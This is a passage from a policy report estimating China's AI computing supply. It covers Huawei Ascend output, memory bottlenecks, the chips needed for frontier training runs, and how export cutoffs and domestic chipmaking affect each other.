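Output need not fall this fast, because about five lithography machines could print the processor dies for all 990,000 Ascend 950s. But the table leaves out yield losses from poor maintenance.

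Chips already in production would soften the effect of a cutoff in the first year. JP Morgan analysts, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. This long production time means Huawei would still be receiving chips months after a factory stopped starting wafers.

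### Counting chips instead of computing

ChinaTalk counted what Huawei and its Chinese competitors had each sold, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Company | Chips | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
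| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Tom's Hardware puts deliveries by Chinese companies at 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Huawei's total. Huawei's Chinese competitors made almost half of the chips but supplied less than a quarter of the computing, because most of their chips were weak. Counting chips without adjusting for their computing power would make China's industry look much stronger than it is.

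Chip counts can also make China's industry look weaker than it is. Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026) cites data giving Chinese companies nearly 41% of China's 2025 AI server market, which suggests foreign suppliers were still ahead. But many of Nvidia's chips in China are H20s, which have little arithmetic power. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than twice the number of Huawei's 910Cs, yet together they provide less than half as much computing as the 910Cs. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing in China, measured by the chips' rated speed.

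The same conversion works for announcements of new data centres. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that one Nvidia Blackwell chip equals 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would therefore equal 31,000 to 36,000 Blackwells.

If Huawei supplies 80% of domestic AI computing, as Epoch AI assumes, counting the other companies raises China's 2026 output from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.1 million. They would add much less if foreign memory supplies stopped. In the model, they get a quarter of CXMT's HBM this year. If they got as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei does, they would add about 36,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the total for chips with Chinese HBM to nearly 160,000.

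### Rival estimates

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, made one of the main competing estimates after President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives his median case and a deliberately aggressive one with twice as many chips. Both assume that Huawei's 2026 output is half 910Cs and half 950s. The table converts his estimates to H100-equivalents at the rates used above.

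| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 640,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million | 1.27 million |
| Patel and colleagues, CXMT's HBM only | 300,000 | 230,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |

The aggressive case looks less extreme now than when it was published. McGuire used 400,000 chips as his median for 2025 and called 800,000 twice the highest public estimate. But Patel and colleagues had already counted 805,000 for that year, and Epoch AI's figure is about the same. Foreign memory may be one reason for the disagreement. McGuire cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, that the HBM shortage would limit production to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Huawei shipped far more than that by using its stockpile.

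The two estimates for Chinese HBM differ partly because Epoch AI allows for the five-month production lag. They also assume different chips. Patel and colleagues counted 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each, while Epoch AI counted 950DTs with 96 gigabytes and a lower arithmetic speed.

All of these figures are based on the chips' specified speeds. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, while its specifications imply 77%. If the rest of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, the 880,000 H100-equivalents would perform like about 690,000.

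### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Nvidia's output that year would be nearly 100 million.

The reason Huawei trails Nvidia changes over this period. Each company's computing output is the amount of working HBM it gets times the computing it pairs with each gigabyte, so the overall gap is Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply multiplied by its advantage in computing per gigabyte.

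| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Working HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT is expanding from a very low level and should improve its yields. The gap in computing per gigabyte widens because Nvidia's chips are gaining speed faster than memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, speed grows about elevenfold in five years and memory less than threefold. Huawei can't match this growth in speed because SMIC's transistors are getting only slightly denser.

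Nvidia's decisions could change this forecast. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte, the Rubin Ultra would have less than three times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's Ascend 960. Nvidia would also get fewer chips from the same supply of HBM, so the gap in total computing would be smaller too.

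Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. Its chips with Chinese HBM would supply as much bandwidth as 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2% of what Nvidia ships that year.

Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million some analysts expect, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. If Huawei made only the Ascend 980 and each was about four times as fast as an H100, its output would be 12–18 million H100-equivalents.

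Making that many chips might take more processor wafers than SMIC can supply. At the yields assumed earlier, making 1.07 million Ascend 950s, equivalent to 540,000 H100s, takes about 4,400 wafers a month. Making the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s would take roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, even with transistors 20% denser. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. SMIC would need only about half as many wafers if it matched TSMC's yields, and a more efficient chip design would also help. But the upper end of the forecast requires success in making both memory and processors.

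These forecasts also assume that China can keep buying foreign machines. The ban on new machines considered in the memory section would halve the HBM wafers available for 2028's chips, cutting Huawei's output from about 1 million H100-equivalents to about 500,000. If existing machines also wore out at 10–30% a year, output would be 300,000 to 430,000. These figures are still far higher than the second-year figures for Chinese HBM in the earlier table, because that table holds output at its 2026 level, while CXMT was supposed to end 2026 with six times the HBM capacity it started with.

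Epoch AI built its model on Huawei's older roadmap, before Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI updated the report on 24 September, a week after Huawei's announcement, and the summary gives the same shares of Nvidia's output. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that some of Huawei's numbers still need a datasheet to back them up.

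Releasing the Ascend 960 earlier wouldn't necessarily give China more computing while HBM is scarce. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 960 with twice the arithmetic speed of a 950 and 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT. The HBM for 240,000 of those 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960s, which would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents instead of 121,000. An earlier release would help more if Huawei reduced the 960's memory or used ordinary memory in the 960PR.

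### Why Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is a poor measure of security

Between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold, but it would rise only from about 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's output. A Chinese hospital network or weapons laboratory that needed 300,000 H100-equivalents would go from having too few to having plenty. The percentage hardly reflects this gain because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a country has to increase its output about sixfold in two years to keep the same share.

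The share can also hide large differences between estimates of China's supply. In McGuire's cases for 2027, Huawei makes 1% of Nvidia's output in the median case and 2% in the aggressive one. Both shares are small, but the difference between them is 1 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Computing already installed

China would also keep most of the chips it already has, so in the first years after a cutoff, those chips would matter as much as new production. The table adds ranges to the four parts of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents at roughly the end of 2025.

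| Source | Median H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |

About 68% of this computing is foreign. If every 910C contains TSMC dies, like the one in the teardown, the share that depends on foreign processors rises to about 86%. China could lose less than this in a cutoff. If it lost only the rented machines, it would keep about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, half of them from Chinese companies.

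The estimate for rented computing is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk built it from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty comes from a ByteDance and Oracle data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate the number of smuggled chips. The first added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to about 530,000. The second estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. Trade records offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference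 would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's stock from demand and again got 2.8 million. It first calculated that running models for users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time raised this to 431,000, and adding chips for training brought it to about 558,000. It then divided by 20%, the share of China's chips it assumed are in use at any moment.

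The agreement between the two totals depends on counting some idle time twice, because the 558,000 that was divided by the share in use already includes idle chips. Averaged over the year, training uses about 34,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the total in use to 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives a stock of 1.4 million. The stock would be 2.8 million only if the share in use were about 10%.

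Chinese official figures are closer to the count of chips inside the country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives a national total of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. The market researcher IDC expected the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s by the end of that year. A Chinese government speech quoted by a ChinaTalk reader gave an end-of-year total equal to about 1.6 million H100s, assuming it also used 16-bit speed. These totals may leave out smuggled chips, which would partly explain why they are lower than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

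Huawei's sales provide another rough check on ChinaTalk's count of 650,000 910Cs. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 large systems built from 910Cs. At 384 chips each, those systems would contain more than 384,000 of the chips, with the rest presumably in smaller servers.

Domestic output of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would bring the stock inside China to about 2.9 million by the end of the year, before any new imports. If all foreign supplies then stopped, including machines and servicing, Huawei would add between 0.9 and 1.3 million over the next three years at the rates in the table, so China would still rely mainly on chips it had before the cutoff. Chip failures would also matter more than they do now. If 5% of installed chips failed each year, China would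 lose 145,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, more than Huawei could replace with chips using Chinese HBM.

Without a chip industry, China would have only its imported chips, about 900,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count, and could not replace any that failed. But it would probably have imported more before the cutoff, because Beijing would have had no domestic chipmakers to protect. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had been allowed into the mainland, they alone would have replaced two-thirds of the computing that Chinese companies had supplied by the end of 2025.

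## Testing whether what is left can train a frontier model in time

By the end of 2026, China should have chips inside its borders equivalent to about 2.9 million H100s, and Huawei could keep adding to them after most kinds of cutoff. That is enough to serve many chatbot users. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world when it comes out, is harder because one developer has to gather a large share of those chips for months, and the number it needs grows every year.

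### How much computing a frontier run takes

Most of a model's training computing has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Analysts usually estimate that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks and use only a few for each token, so only the active weights count. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version of the model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25, operations.

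The largest training run in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. American developers rarely publish these figures, so newer models may well have passed it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Extending that trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2026.

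Chinese runs are much smaller. Tech Buzz China estimates 10^25 operations for LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and 2.4 × 10^25 for Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot. The K3 figure relies on a guess about how much text Moonshot used, which the company hasn't disclosed. Chinese runs may also be growing more slowly. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same rule, and DeepSeek roughly tripled that in 16 months. This is growth of about 2.3 times a year, less than half the frontier's rate, but it reflects only one developer.

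### Converting operations into chips

The number of chips a run needs is:

chips = operations / (seconds × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 10^27 operations needs about 370,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic, and 35% is reasonable for a well-run cluster. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is 10^27 / (7.776 million × 989 trillion × 0.35).

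| Run | Operations | H100-equivalents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 or LongCat-2.0 | 10^25 | 3,700 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8,900 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 186,000 |
| Round-number frontier run | 10^27 | 370,000 |
| Trend for July 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 930,000 |

A developer can use fewer chips by training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a run done entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need half as many chips. The saving is smaller in practice because some steps need more precision. Ascend 950s can use this method, but 910Cs can't.

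A developer can also make do with fewer chips by training for longer. Training for 180 days instead of 90 halves the number of chips needed, and Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But the model then comes out three months later, and at a growth rate of fivefold a year, the compute used to train frontier models increases by half in that time.

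### Comparing the need with the supply

The next table shows the share of each supply that a 90-day training run would occupy. The yearly figures are Huawei's output under the cutoffs described in the previous section.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Kimi K3 | Grok 4 | 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in China, end of 2026 | 2.9 million | 0.3% | 6% | 13% |
| One year's output, no foreign finished chips | 880,000 | 1% | 21% | 42% |
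| No stockpiled or smuggled memory either | 500,000 | 2% | 37% | 74% |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 7% | 155% | 310% |
| Third year without foreign machines or servicing | 208,000–385,000 | 2–4% | 48–89% | 96–178% |

A 10^27 run would be harder than the first row suggests, because most of those chips are needed for other work. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users accounts for 77% of China's demand for computing. If that share of the 2.9 million chips served users, about 670,000 would be left for training. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the shortage to get worse and says China's demand for AI computing is growing exponentially.

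No single developer has all of that either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. A Chinese developer with the same share of China's 2.9 million H100-equivalents would have 290,000 to 435,000. If it used half of them for one training run, it could perform 4–6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about as many as it took to train Grok 4. Beijing could order companies to pool their chips, but Tech Buzz China points out that different makers' chips use different software, networks and number formats, and there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several kinds.

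The limit seems lower for now, judging by actual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If Huawei used the whole site for one training run, it could do about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A run the size of Grok 4 would take nearly seven months, and one of 10^27 operations would take more than a year. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

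By contrast, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 90-day training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. So the fivefold trend looks physically possible for 2026, whether or not anyone has trained a model that large.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

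News reports often say that a company "trained" a model on Huawei chips without specifying the stage. Developers first pretrain a model, then post-train it with fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, and finally serve it to users. Pretraining is the hardest test of a cluster because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks. Reinforcement learning requires less communication between chips because separate groups can generate answers independently.

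DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends is the best-known evidence against Chinese chips, but it happened in 2025 and is weak evidence about later software. The evidence from its next model, V4, is harder to interpret. Tech Buzz China cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of V4's training, but Huawei didn't specify a stage in its own statement. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it tested one of its communication methods on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but it gave speedups only for running the model and published only the Nvidia version of the code.

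According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China calculates that these could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current serving load and much of its post-training. They would also have been enough, on paper, to pretrain V4. But V4 came out in April, only weeks after Huawei's first Ascend 950s entered mass production, so DeepSeek most likely pretrained it on Nvidia chips and used Ascends to help afterwards.

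Meituan's LongCat-2.0 model is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pretraining. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips, more than 50,000 of them. Meituan's description of the model, *LongCat-2.0*, says the run took millions of accelerator-days and never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Tech Buzz China finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published the run's length, utilisation or failure rate.

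Meituan hasn't named the chips it used to train LongCat, but it has said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests something like Huawei's older 910B. At least some 910Bs have TSMC dies, so LongCat's "domestic" chips may contain foreign silicon, and probably foreign memory too. The run is good evidence that Chinese engineers can train on Huawei's designs, but weaker evidence that China could make the chips for another such run after a cutoff.

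Other cases are smaller or cover only part of the process:

| Model | Stage on Chinese chips | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | Full training | About 6,000 Ascends, 30% utilisation |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image | Full training, according to Zhipu | An image generator, far smaller than a leading language model |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, adapted by a Shenzhen institute | Post-training | Ascend 910Cs, 34% utilisation |

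TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs it plans to order for serving and has no plans to train on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the site may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but thinks they could use Chinese ones at extra cost if they had to.

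### Why Ascend clusters fall short of their rated speed

Developers program Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes its main parts: a runtime that sends work to the chip, a library of routines, a compiler, and software for passing data between chips. An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch, the tool most developers use to build models. The Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

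A new model design often needs routines that the library lacks or performs badly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes this problem in the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's post-training of DeepSeek V4-Pro on 910Cs. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chips' main arithmetic units over 90% busy. But V4 also uses sparse attention, which looks up selected parts of a long text instead of all of it. The sparse attention routines spent most of their time moving data and took about a quarter of the chips' computing time.

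Passing data between chips took another 52% of the total. With the published recipe, the institute got 11.67% utilisation. Its engineers raised that to 34.22% by dividing the model differently among the chips, shifting some work to ordinary processors and rewriting slow routines. A 10^27 run would need 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the lower rate and 380,000 at the higher rate, which is almost the same as in the original calculation. Good engineering can therefore have the same effect as tripling the number of chips, though the institute showed this for post-training and not for a long pretraining run.

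Utilisation figures like these usually leave out time lost to failures. Suppose each chip interrupts a run once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 50,000 chips then stops about once an hour, and if each stop wastes 15 minutes, the developer loses a quarter of its training time. Weaker chips make this worse because the developer needs more of them, and a cluster with twice as many chips stops twice as often. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but it hasn't said from what level.

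Tech Buzz China assumes that Ascends run at 30% utilisation and that 40–75% of the time goes into useful training, so a 10^27-FLOP training run needs between 580,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. For the same reason, Tech Buzz China counts one Nvidia GB300 as eight to ten Ascends in training, although the GB300 is only about five times as fast as a 950DT on paper.

By the same analysis, a training run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days. Scaling that estimate up to 10^27 operations gives 1.1 million of them, more than three times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

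### What very large linked systems add

Huawei's next large linked system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due around the end of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. Its rated speed is about that of 4,100 H100s, so a training run of 10^27 operations would need about 90 SuperPoDs, even at 35% utilisation with no lost time.

Mixtures of experts suit these systems. Developers can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip stores fewer, but every token then has to travel to the chips with the right experts and back. DeepSeek calculates that for V4-Pro, one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A 950 doing 1,000 trillion operations per second would need about 164 gigabytes per second, and Huawei's links can send about 1,000.

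The Shenzhen results support the same conclusion. Traffic between experts took under 8% of the total time on Huawei's existing 384-chip system, and most of the delay came from other kinds of communication, such as combining partial results. But any chip in that system can reach any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that distant chips in the Atlas 950 share links that may become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters. Nvidia's 72-chip racks avoid this problem within the rack, but each chip's link speed falls to a ninth outside it.

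The 950 should also be easier to program, since Huawei added hardware for the style of parallel code that CUDA uses. If a cutoff forced more developers onto Ascends, they would find more faults in CANN and Huawei would have more reason to fix them. Those fixes could improve utilisation within a year or two, much sooner than China could replace ASML's machines.

### AI timelines and chip timelines

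Some leaders of AI laboratories expect general AI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, within two or three years. Forecasters expect Chinese replacements for ASML's machines in the 2030s. If the laboratory leaders are right, those replacements will come too late to affect who builds general AI first. The calculations below estimate what China would have if all foreign supplies stopped at the start of 2027 and decisive progress, an advance that later developers would struggle to catch up with, came by a given date.

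For 2028, the table extends the frontier trend from Grok 4 at four and five times a year.

| Date | Operations in a frontier run | H100-equivalents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 2.0–2.5 × 10^27 | 740,000–930,000 |
| Mid-2027 | 0.8–1.3 × 10^28 | 3.0–4.6 million |
| Mid-2028 | 3.2–6.3 × 10^28 | 12–23 million |

Growth could slow before then, since the last row is as much as Nvidia's entire estimated output for 2026. But by mid-2028, China would have only about 3.5 million H100-equivalents inside the country, even if none of its chips failed. Even using all of them, it could not train a frontier model. Its chip industry would still make a big difference, because without it China would have about 900,000. On this timeline, chips installed before the cutoff matter far more than progress in lithography.

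If decisive progress comes by 2032, foreign machines matter most. At Huawei's 2026 output and the wear rates used earlier, China would add 1.2–1.9 million H100-equivalents over five years without new machines or servicing. If 5% of chips failed each year, it would also lose about 650,000 of the 2.9 million it started with, so its total would grow by less than half. CXMT's planned expansion could make this estimate too pessimistic, but China could make far more chips with continued access to foreign machines. In Epoch AI's optimistic calculation, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone.

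After about 2035, China's own lithography could let its factories grow without ASML, and its chip industry would then give much better protection against cutoffs. No one can calculate now whether that would be enough to train a frontier model, because extending the fivefold trend to 2035 gives a training run about ten million times the size of Grok 4's, which is hard to imagine anyone building.

The value of Beijing's import policy also depends on these dates. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be enough for a 10^27-operation training run, with more than a third left over. Keeping them out protects Huawei's market, which may be worthwhile if the important advances come in the late 2030s. If the advances come by 2028, China is giving up computing power it could use in order to protect an industry that won't be independent in time.

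A country might gain more from running many copies of a good model to do research than from training a frontier model. Ascend chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Tech Buzz China estimates that about three 950DTs match one GB300 at serving models.

### Whether efficient methods make up for fewer chips

Chinese developers may not need as much computing power as their American competitors. They can use more efficient algorithms, study published research and train their models on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation. If these methods keep them only a few months behind, a chip shortage matters much less than the calculations above suggest.

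The 2026 evidence supports a good part of this argument. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best American models by about three to six months in reasoning, based on comparisons with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training V4 took 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. If the computing used to train frontier models grew fivefold a year, it would have passed V4's level in early 2023. DeepSeek was therefore about three years behind in computing but, by its own estimate, less than a year behind in ability.

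DeepSeek had an interest in making the gap look small, but others also find Chinese models competitive. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China's AI models at parity with those of the G7 countries and their partners, but rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards efficient methods after the 2022 chip controls, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift. V4 needs 27% as much computing per token as its predecessor when working with a million tokens of text.

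Training a model that trails the frontier takes far fewer chips than training a leading one. Kimi K3 used about 1% of the computing that the trend projects for mid-2026. If 1% of the trend level is still enough in mid-2028, a Chinese developer will need 120,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. China's installed chips would meet that need after any of the cutoffs, but a year's output of Ascends with Chinese HBM would barely reach 120,000.

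Tech Buzz China thinks the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, because developers also try out designs on smaller models, test data and do post-training. It estimates that a program to develop a model like K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. China can spare that many today. A program 20 times as large, which is roughly what the 1% rule implies for 2028, would need 1–2 million.

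Most of the evidence also comes from developers who still have Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to save theirs for their most important training runs. Meituan's LongCat is the better test of what Chinese chips can do. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Outside tests place LongCat lower, around the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

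Distillation would also be vulnerable in a cutoff, because it depends on access to American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. American companies could block more of these accounts, or keep their best models for internal use. In June, the US government showed that it could restrict foreign access to models too. Chinese developers would keep the answers they had already collected and the methods they had learned, but they would find it harder to stay only a few months behind just as they lost access to new chips.

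## Weighing how a domestic industry changes the chance of a cutoff

The calculations so far assume a cutoff and estimate how much computing China would keep. But China's chip industry can also change the chance of a cutoff, because foreign governments watch its progress and companies that sell to China lose business to it.

In the two-country example from the first section, country A imports 100 units a year and can expect 80 on average, given a one-in-five chance of a cutoff. Suppose country B also imports 100 but makes another 30 at home. With the same chance of a cutoff, B can expect 110. If building its factories raises that chance to one in two, B can expect 80, the same as A, although it still has 30 units in the worst case. The chance of a cutoff would therefore have to rise a lot to cancel the average gain from home production. A smaller rise would be enough if the cutoff also stopped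 the foreign machines in B's factories.

### How home production changes the decision to cut off supplies

A cutoff does less damage when the buyer has a substitute. American export rules include a procedure for lifting a control when a comparable foreign product is available in sufficient quantity. The Commerce Department used it in 2015 for a type of etching machine, after American toolmakers pointed out that AMEC was making a comparable one in China. But in October 2022 Washington restricted etching machines for China's advanced factories, even though AMEC's had improved since 2015. Washington's aim had widened from keeping particular technologies away from the Chinese military to holding back advanced chipmaking as a whole, which made it worth denying China even machines it could partly replace.

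A substitute also lowers the cost of imposing a cutoff, because there are fewer sales to lose. Suppose a cutoff is worth 100 to the government imposing it and costs its companies 40 in lost sales. If the buyer learns to make half of what it imported, those figures fall to 50 and 20, and the government still gains 30. Substitution can make the cutoff a net loss only if the cutoff also brings some harm that doesn't shrink, such as retaliation. If retaliation does 40 in harm, the government gains 20 at first (100 − 40 − 40) but loses 10 once the buyer can replace half its imports (50 − 20 − 40). Home production therefore deters a cutoff best when the buyer can also retaliate.

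Part of the cost of a cutoff would come from its effect on Chinese factories that don't make AI chips. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting CXMT and YMTC off from ASML would push up worldwide memory prices, which had already risen about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. American data centres and phone buyers would pay those higher prices too.

Progress can also hasten a cutoff, because a government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it soon. Suppose a ban on machines denies China 50 units of computing a year until China can make its own machines, and the countries that impose the ban lose the equivalent of 120 units by doing so.

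| Years until China can replace the machines | Units denied by a ban now | Units denied by a ban next year | Does a ban pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 350 | Yes |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | Yes, but not for much longer |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | No |

News that shortens the expected wait for a domestic substitute from eight years to four makes a ban less valuable but more urgent. Progress protects China from a ban only once the wait is short. Forecasts for domestic lithography point to the 2030s, so news of progress there could still prompt a ban.

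The record doesn't clearly show that Chinese advances have led Washington to tighten its controls. Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC in August 2023, and Washington tightened its rules that October, but BIS had been preparing the update for months. In 2026, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act at the start of April, almost four months before the news that Aishengna was making immersion machines. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) relayed a Dutch report of new American pressure in late August, a month after that news, but the pressure was for a bill that already existed.

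YMTC is a better example of success attracting a cutoff. In 2022 Apple was preparing to buy YMTC's flash memory for iPhones, and several American senators objected. BIS restricted sales to the company that December. BIS gave a different reason, the risk that YMTC would pass American technology to other restricted companies, so even this case isn't conclusive.

### Who still has a reason to object

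Companies that sell a lot to China have a reason to lobby against a cutoff, and they lose that reason as Chinese suppliers take their customers. ASML and Nvidia are now at different stages of this process.

China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. CSIS's lower figure of 27% is probably China's share of total revenue, which includes servicing. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML expects about 20% this year. Still, IO+ estimates that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk, and ASML has argued publicly against the act with the Dutch government's help.

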